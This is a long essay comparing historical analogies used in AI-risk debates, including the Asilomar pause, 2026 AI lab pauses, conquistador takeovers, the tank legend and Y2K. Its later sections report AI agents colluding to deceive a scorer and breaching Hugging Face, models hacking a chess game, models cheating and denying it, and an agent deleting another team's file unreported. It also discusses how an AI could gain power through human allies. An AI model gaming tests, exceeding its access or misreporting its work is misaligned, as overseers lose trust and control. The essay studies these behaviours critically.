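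We can't tell from official statements what China would do. President Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, but in 1946 Gromyko called for a complete ban on atomic weapons while the Soviet Union was building one. Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. If the American or Chinese government offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, that would be much better evidence of its intentions, especially if it did not require the other to admit inspectors first.

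## Did Asilomar show that scientists can restrain themselves?

In July 1974, a committee of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. They did so without a treaty or inspectors. Seven months later, scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on rules for resuming the work. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, calls the meeting a byword for how scientists can reach agreement on a thorny subject. In October 2026, Fountain and KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (2026) raised it on American public radio as a possible guide for AI developers.

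### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from bacteria to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz intended to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a course that June, one of her teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might spread among people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work in the autumn, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Mertz also gave up the project. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether such discoveries benefited it.

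Joining DNA soon became much easier. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described his work with Stanley Cohen of Stanford at a conference in New Hampshire. They had spliced together DNA that made bacteria resistant to two antibiotics. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* published their letter in September. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

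Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974 and announced its conclusions on 18 July. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also asked them not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could carry it into other cells. It asked them only to "carefully weigh" similar experiments with animal DNA.

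About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the last morning the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a statement that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. The organisers had hoped to avoid formal votes, but Berg called one on their whole report. Only four or five people opposed it, among them Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen complained that he could not support a text he had not seen. The report matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and ruled out a few.

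The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted these recommendations as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976 and began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978.

Later accounts sometimes make the pause longer or broader than it was. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the Asilomar group recommended extending the moratorium, but the group had voted to end it. Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a detailed study of what the event could teach people working on AI, counts three types of postponed experiment, apparently including the one that Berg's committee only wanted scientists to weigh.

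### Why scientists complied

Grace found that everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it. This is impressive because nobody enforced it. But it lasted only seven months, and Berg's committee had limited it to a short list of experiments, partly so that others would accept it.

The NIH paid for most of the research and made compliance with the rules that came out of Asilomar a condition of its grants, so nearly all academic biologists had to follow them. Companies did not have to, but according to Grace they followed the rules more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to do so and more money to spend on safety.

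Fear of lawsuits and government regulation also helped produce the agreement. On the evening before the final vote, the law professor Roger Dworkin told the scientists what might happen in court if one of their organisms harmed somebody. He added that the US secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their safety rules. According to Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the controversy that followed, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to agree. Many of them hoped that limiting their own work would keep legislators away. This weakens Asilomar as an argument for letting AI companies regulate themselves, since the biologists acted partly because they expected the government to act if they did not.

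Commercial interests were already involved during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the splicing technique, although the named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Berg had reservations about patenting academic research. He also knew that news of the application could make the conference look like a way to restart work on a profitable technology. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, a summary of Cobb's article, reports that one organiser knew of the application and kept quiet, and that the patent eventually earned about $255 million. Some participants knew too. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiment, asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

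The race between laboratories to clone the insulin gene was a harder test of the rules. In January 1977 a UCSF researcher, apparently by mistake, began using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept using the material until early March, and only later destroyed it. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

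The rules were strictest for natural genes from higher organisms, because a fragment of natural DNA might carry something unknown and dangerous. Boyer's new company, Genentech, had chemists build an artificial insulin gene instead, which avoided both the restrictions and much of the danger they addressed. Yi argues that without Asilomar a different laboratory might have won the race. The rules clearly affected what people did, although the UCSF episode shows that scientists in a hurry could break them.

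### What the organisers kept off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the new techniques in weapons. The organisers had considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, but decided against it when he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research. On the third day, participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, said that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Roy Curtiss, who was there, told Greenfieldboyce (2025), a reporter for American public radio, that the scientists were "essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society".

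Berg and Baltimore both defend the conference's narrow agenda. They say it succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions, and that the same format would not suit a subject such as stem cell research, where the dispute is not about the science. Veterans of the conference held a reunion there 25 years later with historians, officials and ethicists. One of the few non-scientists at the original meeting writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they agreed the original had worked only because the organisers limited it to safety.

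*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that the Soviet Union had begun FERMENT, a programme to make biological weapons with recombinant DNA, before the conference met. Three Soviet scientists attended, and according to the South Seattle Emerald, they hid their links to weapons research and let the others believe that Soviet biology was far behind. In the last minutes of the conference, a Soviet spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

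The newspaper also reports that the organisers justified leaving out weapons by pointing to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. If so, Baltimore did not know the treaty well. Shortly after the conference, he said at a meeting that an international treaty would be a good idea, and an American arms control official phoned to tell him that the convention already covered new biological weapons. The convention came into force a month after Asilomar, but the Soviet Union continued its secret work despite being a member.

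A treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme, so a debate at Asilomar would hardly have done so. The Soviet case still weakens the claim that scientists everywhere restrained themselves. FERMENT's existence does not prove that its staff did any of the postponed experiments in those seven months, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could check.

A meeting like Asilomar would suit some AI dangers much better than others. AI researchers could probably agree on how to isolate a model during testing, which is close to the biologists' question of how to stop a bacterium escaping from a laboratory. But misuse by criminals or governments, racing between rivals and the gradual loss of human influence all depend on what people want to do with AI, and Asilomar's organisers deliberately set aside questions of that kind in 1975.

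### Dangers that did not appear

Recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. There were already some reassuring signs in January 1973, when Berg held a smaller conference at Asilomar on tumour viruses. Several million people had received polio vaccine containing SV40, and the available records did not suggest any change in their cancer rate. Berg then tested his own laboratory staff and found that they all had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to the virus, but none had fallen ill.

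More evidence came after 1975. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth dismissed the fear that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ. Researchers also found that animal genes contain extra stretches of DNA, called introns, which bacteria apparently cannot process, so an animal gene that got into a bacterium by accident would probably not work there.

The pause could still have been reasonable, because even a small chance of a cancer epidemic can justify stopping for a few months. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The experiments that could show whether the work was dangerous were often the ones that scientists were afraid to do, a difficulty that AI developers may recognise.

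However, because there was so little danger, nobody can tell whether the precautions would have worked. Grace illustrates the problem with an imaginary organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month. Suppose that stricter procedures reduce this to about once every two months. They halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. The rules drawn up after Asilomar probably made laboratories safer, because many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. But one of the main safeguards, a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, proved hardier than its makers expected.

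*Scientific slop*, an article about AI and genetic research, draws a harsher conclusion. It claims that competition led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade, and that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively". This omits the evidence for looser rules that had accumulated by then. The scientists had expected from the start to loosen the rules as they learned more, and parts of the original agreement survive in American guidelines. Yi does think that commercial pressure contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the evidence, because both favoured looser rules. AI may be a harder test of scientists' restraint if the evidence of danger and the profits from ignoring it both grow.

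### Grace's comparison with AI

Grace's study began with six features of AI risk that made preparing for it look unpromising, which Grace settled on after talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The danger is unlike earlier ones, few eminent scientists worry about it, and predicting it takes complicated reasoning. The precautions are of little use if the danger is not real, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and people have to start at least fifteen years ahead. If Asilomar had shared these features and succeeded anyway, that would have been a reason for optimism about AI.

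Asilomar only partly resembles the problem of AI risk. The biologists faced a fairly new danger, but gloves and quarantine would still have been familiar responses to a new germ, whereas there is no familiar response to a world governed by machines. Predicting the danger required combining several sciences, and the participants were not experts in most of them. Their precautions improved laboratory safety in general but otherwise had little value unless the danger was real. They could not safely test for the danger by releasing a few organisms.

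The cases differed on the other two features. Eminent scientists led the effort in 1975, and three of the five conference organisers won Nobel Prizes. Grace concluded that the risks were "overwhelmingly immediate". The participants were thinking about experiments they could already do, and Baltimore recalled spending little time on anything more than about five years away. A precedent for successful early action would have been useful to MIRI, but its own researcher reported that Asilomar was not one.

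Both of these differences have shrunk since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, two of the best-known figures in AI, now warn of its dangers. Some of the dangers have also become immediate. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's model got out of its test environment. Researchers at an AI conference today could spend their time on work already under way, as the biologists did.

In other respects, AI now resembles Asilomar less. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the biologists reached agreement partly because their field was small, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a similar agreement harder now. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests get involved, but in AI those interests are already involved.

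Grace's verdict on Asilomar is mixed. The conference achieved its short-term aims of holding the pause, reaching agreement and producing rules that people mostly followed. It also gave scientists rules they could adapt quickly, and spared them a federal law. Whether that was good for everyone else depends on whether scientists or governments are better at regulating such work. Grace also doubts that the conference would have halted a large part of the field if the evidence of danger had been stronger but still inconclusive. Many participants badly wanted to get back to work, and some believed on principle that nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

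### The public joins in

The dispute continued after the scientists agreed. In the summer of 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing on plans for recombinant DNA research in the city, home to Harvard and MIT. Vellucci warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. His warning applied the stage and film version of *Frankenstein* to bacteria. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!"

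The city then set up a review board of citizens, who met in public twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH rules, adding a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. Several other university towns held similar debates and made their own rules.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that these local laws helped biotechnology companies to operate around Boston, and the area now has the densest cluster of them in the world. Academics resented inspection by city officials with no technical training, but companies and their backers valued knowing what the rules would be. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, an article about this research, explains that lenders and property developers wanted signs that laboratories were a sound long-term investment. *Asilomar Goes Underground*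 finds that towns therefore kept passing such laws even as people became less worried about the hazards.

Boston's success counts against the claim that strict rules inevitably send a new industry elsewhere. It does not prove that regulation caused the boom, because Boston also had great universities and plenty of capital. But AI companies can move more easily than firms with specialised laboratories, and a city council can't inspect a model that runs in another state.

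Participants and scholars of the period disagree about how Asilomar affected public trust. Berg believes that scientists gained much trust by raising the alarm about their own research and accepting strict rules. He also thinks that the presence of journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended, kept it from looking like a secret meeting. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, replies that such self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. The angry hearings, lawsuits and bills in Congress in the years just after 1975 give Hurlbut some support. Berg could answer that the anger would have been worse if outsiders had discovered the danger first, and he may be right, because people forgive someone who volunteers bad news much more easily.

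### From Asilomar to the AI pauses

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, a subject the biologists would have ruled out. But the principles included no request to stop a particular piece of work, and nobody was obliged to follow them.

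The institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to Berg's. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The laboratories did not stop, and governments did not impose a moratorium. Many well-known researchers signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. The scientists who asked for a pause in 1974 included people who would otherwise have done the experiments themselves. Curtiss, for example, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop some of his own.

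By the autumn of 2026, some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and two companies had announced pauses. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model while it improved security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

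| | Biologists | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
| How long | July 1974 to February 1975 | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Who had to stop | Every laboratory in the world, by request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who decided | A committee of scientists in the field, with the National Academy's backing | The company | The company |
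| Who enforced it | Nobody | The company | The company |

The companies interrupted work that is more central to their business than the two kinds of experiment were to most biologists' research, but they stopped for much less time. The interruptions may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

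The biggest difference is that the 1974 moratorium applied to everyone, whereas each company that paused in 2026 stopped alone. So only the moratorium solved the collective action problem that Fountain describes, at least for a few experiments.

They are more like Berg's private decision in 1971, which went badly for him. While his laboratory held back, Cohen and Boyer used a technique that Mertz had helped to discover and became the first to copy spliced DNA in bacteria. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, joined them to put frog DNA into bacteria. Berg heard about the experiment only when it was over, and was upset that his group had lost its claim to be first.

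Berg's restraint did some good. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because he had seen what happened to Mertz's project and wanted something less likely to alarm people, so the rivals who overtook Berg did so with a safer experiment. An AI company that pauses alone can hope its rivals will also choose something safer, but it can't make them. The NIH could make the biologists who came after Berg follow rules because nearly all of them depended on its grants. No single funder has that power over AI companies, so getting them all to follow the same rules will probably require a government.

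## Did the other stock examples happen as told?

Historians can reconstruct the Asilomar conference from letters, reports and participants' memories. Many of the shorter examples in AI debates are harder to check, because speakers mention them in a sentence or two and rarely give a source. Some happened roughly as told, others happened quite differently, and the most alarming one, about a drone that killed its operator, never happened.

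### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, offers the Spanish conquistadors as a counterexample to a common doubt about AI takeover, that an AI starting in one laboratory, with little money and no army, would seem to need almost magical technology to defeat everyone else. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he took Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Their weapons and tactics were better than their opponents', but not vastly better, so Kokotajlo thinks a modestly superior AI might manage something similar.

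These are the numbers on arrival. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies for the final assault on Tenochtitlán, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies may have been about the same size, and at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish.

The historian Matthew Restall gives these allies a central place in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Mexico was home to many mutually hostile peoples, who looked for partners against the strongest local power. The most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. Kokotajlo wrongly describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling against them. Tlaxcala's leaders had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlán and could reasonably think that they were using Cortés. Spanish control then spread slowly, and at first the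 conquerors left most local rulers in power and collected tribute through the existing system. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Spanish control in writing that Cortés "ruled the place" two years after invading.

Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish force, which had come to arrest Cortés. The disease killed many of his allies and enemies, but few Spaniards. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the survivors fought a civil war over the succession. Some critics think disease explains both conquests better than weapons or cunning. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger than the invaders. But a society that has lost most of its people and its leaders is in a worse position than a healthy society a tenth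 of its original size, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. This objection is stronger for Peru than for Mexico, where the defenders held out through a long siege.

Kokotajlo's third case avoids the problem of disease. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo had not heard of him before writing the post, but guessed from the first two cases that there would be a third. Predicting a third case is better than picking three favourites, but a search for successful conquerors will not turn up the failures. When someone asked about failures at a talk, transcribed as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and added that this had nearly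 happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

Popular versions add that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god. Kokotajlo rightly rejects this. A commenter on the talk traces the claim to Francisco López de Gómara, who wrote decades later from interviews with conquistadors who had returned to Spain. The historian Camilla Townsend argued in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the legend took shape after the conquest, and that Spanish technology explains much more of the outcome than the legend does. Dropping the legend slightly strengthens Kokotajlo's argument, because the Aztecs lost even though they knew they were fighting men.

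Kokotajlo does not see the allies as an objection either. In the talk, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing more allies for the next battle. In the 2020 post's scenario, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers.

This is a good reply, but it changes the threat model. The danger becomes human rivals who each give an AI more power to beat the others, as the Tlaxcalans did with Cortés, rather than a machine that overpowers everyone. Keeping an AI inside a laboratory would not prevent that, because people would let it out on purpose. The argument also needs the AI to want to rule. Cortés wanted to before he landed, and the events in Mexico can't show whether an AI would.

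### The tanks and the weather

In a favourite story about machine learning, the US Army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. It makes no mistakes on photographs it has never seen, but fails when the Pentagon tests it. Someone then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

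Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, and almost every detail changes from one to the next. The researchers work in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the photos with tanks are sometimes the sunny ones. In one version, the photos differ in how a laboratory developed the film. Nobody names the researchers or cites a report by them.

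The oldest printed version Branwen found is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, although Hubert seems to have told the story in a BBC documentary the year before. The article calls the story a "legend", but Hubert left out that word when he retold it in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman also looked for the source, and describes his search in *Detecting Tanks*. He thought he had found the original study in a well-known set of military images, but ruled it out because the 1992 article came out before it.

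The story may have begun as a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Eliezer Yudkowsky that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested to the speaker that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at the company Philco-Ford, though this is a guess because Fredkin did not name the speaker. Kanal and Randall published a paper on the work in 1964. Their method removed overall brightness from the photographs, so it may not have been able to make this mistake. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final report. If Branwen is right, the secrecy kept anyone from answering Fredkin, and people who repeated his suggestion began to tell it as fact.

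Networks do sometimes make this kind of error. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days, and the program learned to classify the pictures by the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich discovered this by checking which parts of the pictures the program relied on.

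A newer story, about a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but learned to detect snow, may be turning into a legend in the same way. The researchers trained the network badly on purpose, to test whether an explanation of its decisions would help people notice the fault.

Branwen also thinks the tank story draws attention to the wrong danger. The network in it fails because the data was collected carelessly, and better photographs would fix that. A misspecified objective is worse, because no amount of data corrects it, and a more capable system will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

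### Cobras, rats and a drone

The cobra bounty story, told as an example of a badly chosen measure, is an unverified anecdote. In the story, the British rulers of Delhi, worried about snakes, pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras to collect the money. When the officials find out and stop paying, the breeders release their snakes, and Delhi has more cobras than before. The economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt* ("The Cobra Effect"), more than fifty years after British rule ended. British officials in India did pay rewards for killing snakes, but people who tell the story cite no contemporary record of the breeding farms or the release.

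Michael Vann, a historian of French colonialism, found a much better case in Hanoi. In 1902 French officials feared that rats from the city's new sewers would spread plague. They hired hunters, who were soon killing thousands of rats a day, and then offered the public one cent for every rat's tail. Officials later noticed live rats without tails. Some people were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed, and others were raising rats on the edge of the city. The officials then dropped the bounty.

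The Hanoi case also fits AI better than the fables of literal obedience do. The rat catchers knew what the French wanted, but they were paid for tails. An AI system may likewise understand a task and still aim at whatever earns its score. The analogy is weaker as an explanation of motive, because the rat catchers were poor and needed the money, and no AI has a motive of that kind.

The drone story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. It lost points when its human operator forbade a strike, so it killed the operator. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

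News organisations reported this as a test. The air force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He has a point, since Nate Soares used the same reasoning in his 2017 talk about a broom with a suspend button. But Hamilton's audience thought he was reporting a result, while Soares presented his example as an argument.

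OpenAI's accident in July 2026 is a documented case that can replace the drone example. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored their hacking test. Hugging Face, the company they attacked, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Nobody died and no agent attacked its operator, so the case doesn't support everything people wanted the drone example to prove.

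### How often do machines cheat?

Branwen lists many other examples of specification gaming. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. A program that played Nintendo games learned to pause *Tetris* so it could never lose. A simulated robot arm was rewarded for appearing to reach an object, and it learned to place itself between the object and the camera.

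These cases are supported by papers or demonstrations, but a few entries on the list are no better sourced than the tank story. One describes a program whose plan for a Mars mission made supplies last by killing two-thirds of the crew, and the only source given is an online username.

None of these examples shows how often systems cheat, because measuring that also requires counting the runs in which a system doesn't cheat. Specification gaming, which people who test language models usually call "reward hacking", is hard to count because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a computer can detect when a model uses one.

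*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win against a chess program that they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. The task had no honest way to succeed, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave on an ordinary one.

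*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated on hacking tasks, though nobody had told them to. Most would not admit it when asked. The institute counts an action as cheating if it is outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. An AI monitor reviews the records of what each model thought and did. Because it may miss some cases, the institute treats its counts as minimum estimates.

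The rate of cheating also depends on what an agent sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted also carried the habit over to new problems, where 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

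Collections of complaints are much less useful for this purpose. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. Its compilers warn that these are "Reports, not verified events", and an AI classifier labelled only 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody knows how many tasks the same users ran without incident, so the collection can't show how often incidents happen.

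The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, is the widest comparison so far. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

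| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may not mean much. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest.

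No anecdote could have revealed that gap. Some models nearly always did the job properly and others usually did not, whereas the stories of the rats, the tanks and the drone suggest that any system with a flawed measure will exploit it. The results count against both the view that specification gaming is a myth and the view that it is inevitable. Even the lowest rate, one run in 125, would mean 8,000 cases per million tasks if it held outside the tests.

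### Trains, the millennium bug and the Luddites

Reassuring stories need the same checks. At a New York Times conference in 2024, the investor Sarah Guo dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe by saying that people had once thought trains and electricity would be "the end of the world" too. Some Victorian doctors did think that the speed and shaking of trains could injure the brain, and newspapers reported on "railway madmen" who attacked other passengers. But these were fears for individual travellers, and there is no sign that any serious body of experts expected railways to end the world. Some leading AI researchers do fear human extinction, so the railway doctors are a poor precedent for them, though the researchers may still be wrong.

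Some fears about railways were also justified. Trains collided, and after a crash near Armagh in Ireland killed about 80 people in 1889, Parliament required safer signalling and better brakes. Railways became safe partly because people took the danger seriously, which the reassuring version of the story omits.

The same omission is more serious in accounts of the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, which many people remember as a false alarm. Old programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. The American programmer Bob Bemer had warned of this in print by 1971. In the late 1990s, some people predicted that aircraft would fall and missiles would launch by accident, but very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

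By then, programmers had spent more than a decade correcting the dates. An international centre backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia worked together to prevent a glitch in their warning systems from starting a nuclear war. A few errors got through. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

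Some countries spent far less on Y2K than the United States and still had few problems. This is good evidence that some of the spending was wasteful, though those countries also benefited from software that others had already repaired. The fault was real, but the predictions of collapse were exaggerated. Y2K is an encouraging precedent for AI only if a similar effort is under way. It was also an easier problem, since everyone knew the deadline and how to fix the fault, and each company had a reason to repair its own machines.

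The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. People now use their name for anyone who hates technology, but in Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, they attacked stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected that some employers used the frames to make shoddy goods and to replace trained workers with cheaper ones, and they often spared the frames of employers who did not. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death.

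Some Luddites did object to the machines themselves. In Yorkshire, the skilled workers who finished woollen cloth attacked shearing frames because the frames did their work. They correctly expected to lose their trade.

People who use the Luddites to show that fears about technology are foolish have therefore chosen the wrong example. A reader commenting on an article in the newsletter Transformer makes a similar point about printing, which destroyed the world of the monks and statesmen who feared it, and adds that old inventions seem harmless mainly because we were born after them. Another reader argues that earlier machines left displaced workers with skills they could use elsewhere, whereas AI may take over the thinking itself. But the Luddites are a precedent only for lost work and the question of who gains from a new machine, so their story gives no reason to fear or dismiss an AI that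 escapes control.

### What a false story can still do

A false story can illustrate a real effect, because an illustration only has to make an idea clear. Students who hear the tank story understand that a program can get the right answers for the wrong reason, and Dietterich's insect case shows that this does happen.

But people seldom tell these stories as invented examples. The drone story was persuasive largely because people thought the US Air Force had seen it happen. When Hamilton corrected himself, listeners who had believed him had reason to doubt the next report too, even if it was as well documented as OpenAI's. A speaker who introduces the drone as a thought experiment avoids this problem and can still make the same argument.

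A made-up story can also mislead people about how systems fail. Branwen worries that the tank story makes neural networks sound like toys whose mistakes are funny and easy to spot. In practice, a system may work well in every ordinary test and fail only when someone deliberately feeds it a misleading input. Engineers also can't use a legend to test tools for finding such faults, because they need a real system that went wrong and a record of what it did.

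False reassurance does a different kind of harm. The tank story may lead people who believe it to check the photographs more carefully than necessary, but someone who believes that Y2K was a hoax may conclude that the repairs were a waste and so oppose similar work on AI. Success in that work will also make it easier to say afterwards that there was never any danger.

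## Do these stories change what people fear or how AI systems behave?

A false or distorted story does more harm if it changes people's minds. According to Quanta Magazine, the audience gasped when Yuval Noah Harari told *The Daily Show* that GPT-4 had tricked a human worker. The gasp shows only that the story startled people for a moment. Researchers have also catalogued stories, surveyed the public and run experiments. Catalogues and surveys can show which ideas are common and which go together, but only an experiment can show that a story caused a fear. The main experiments measured opinions straight after people finished reading.

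### Four hopes and four fears

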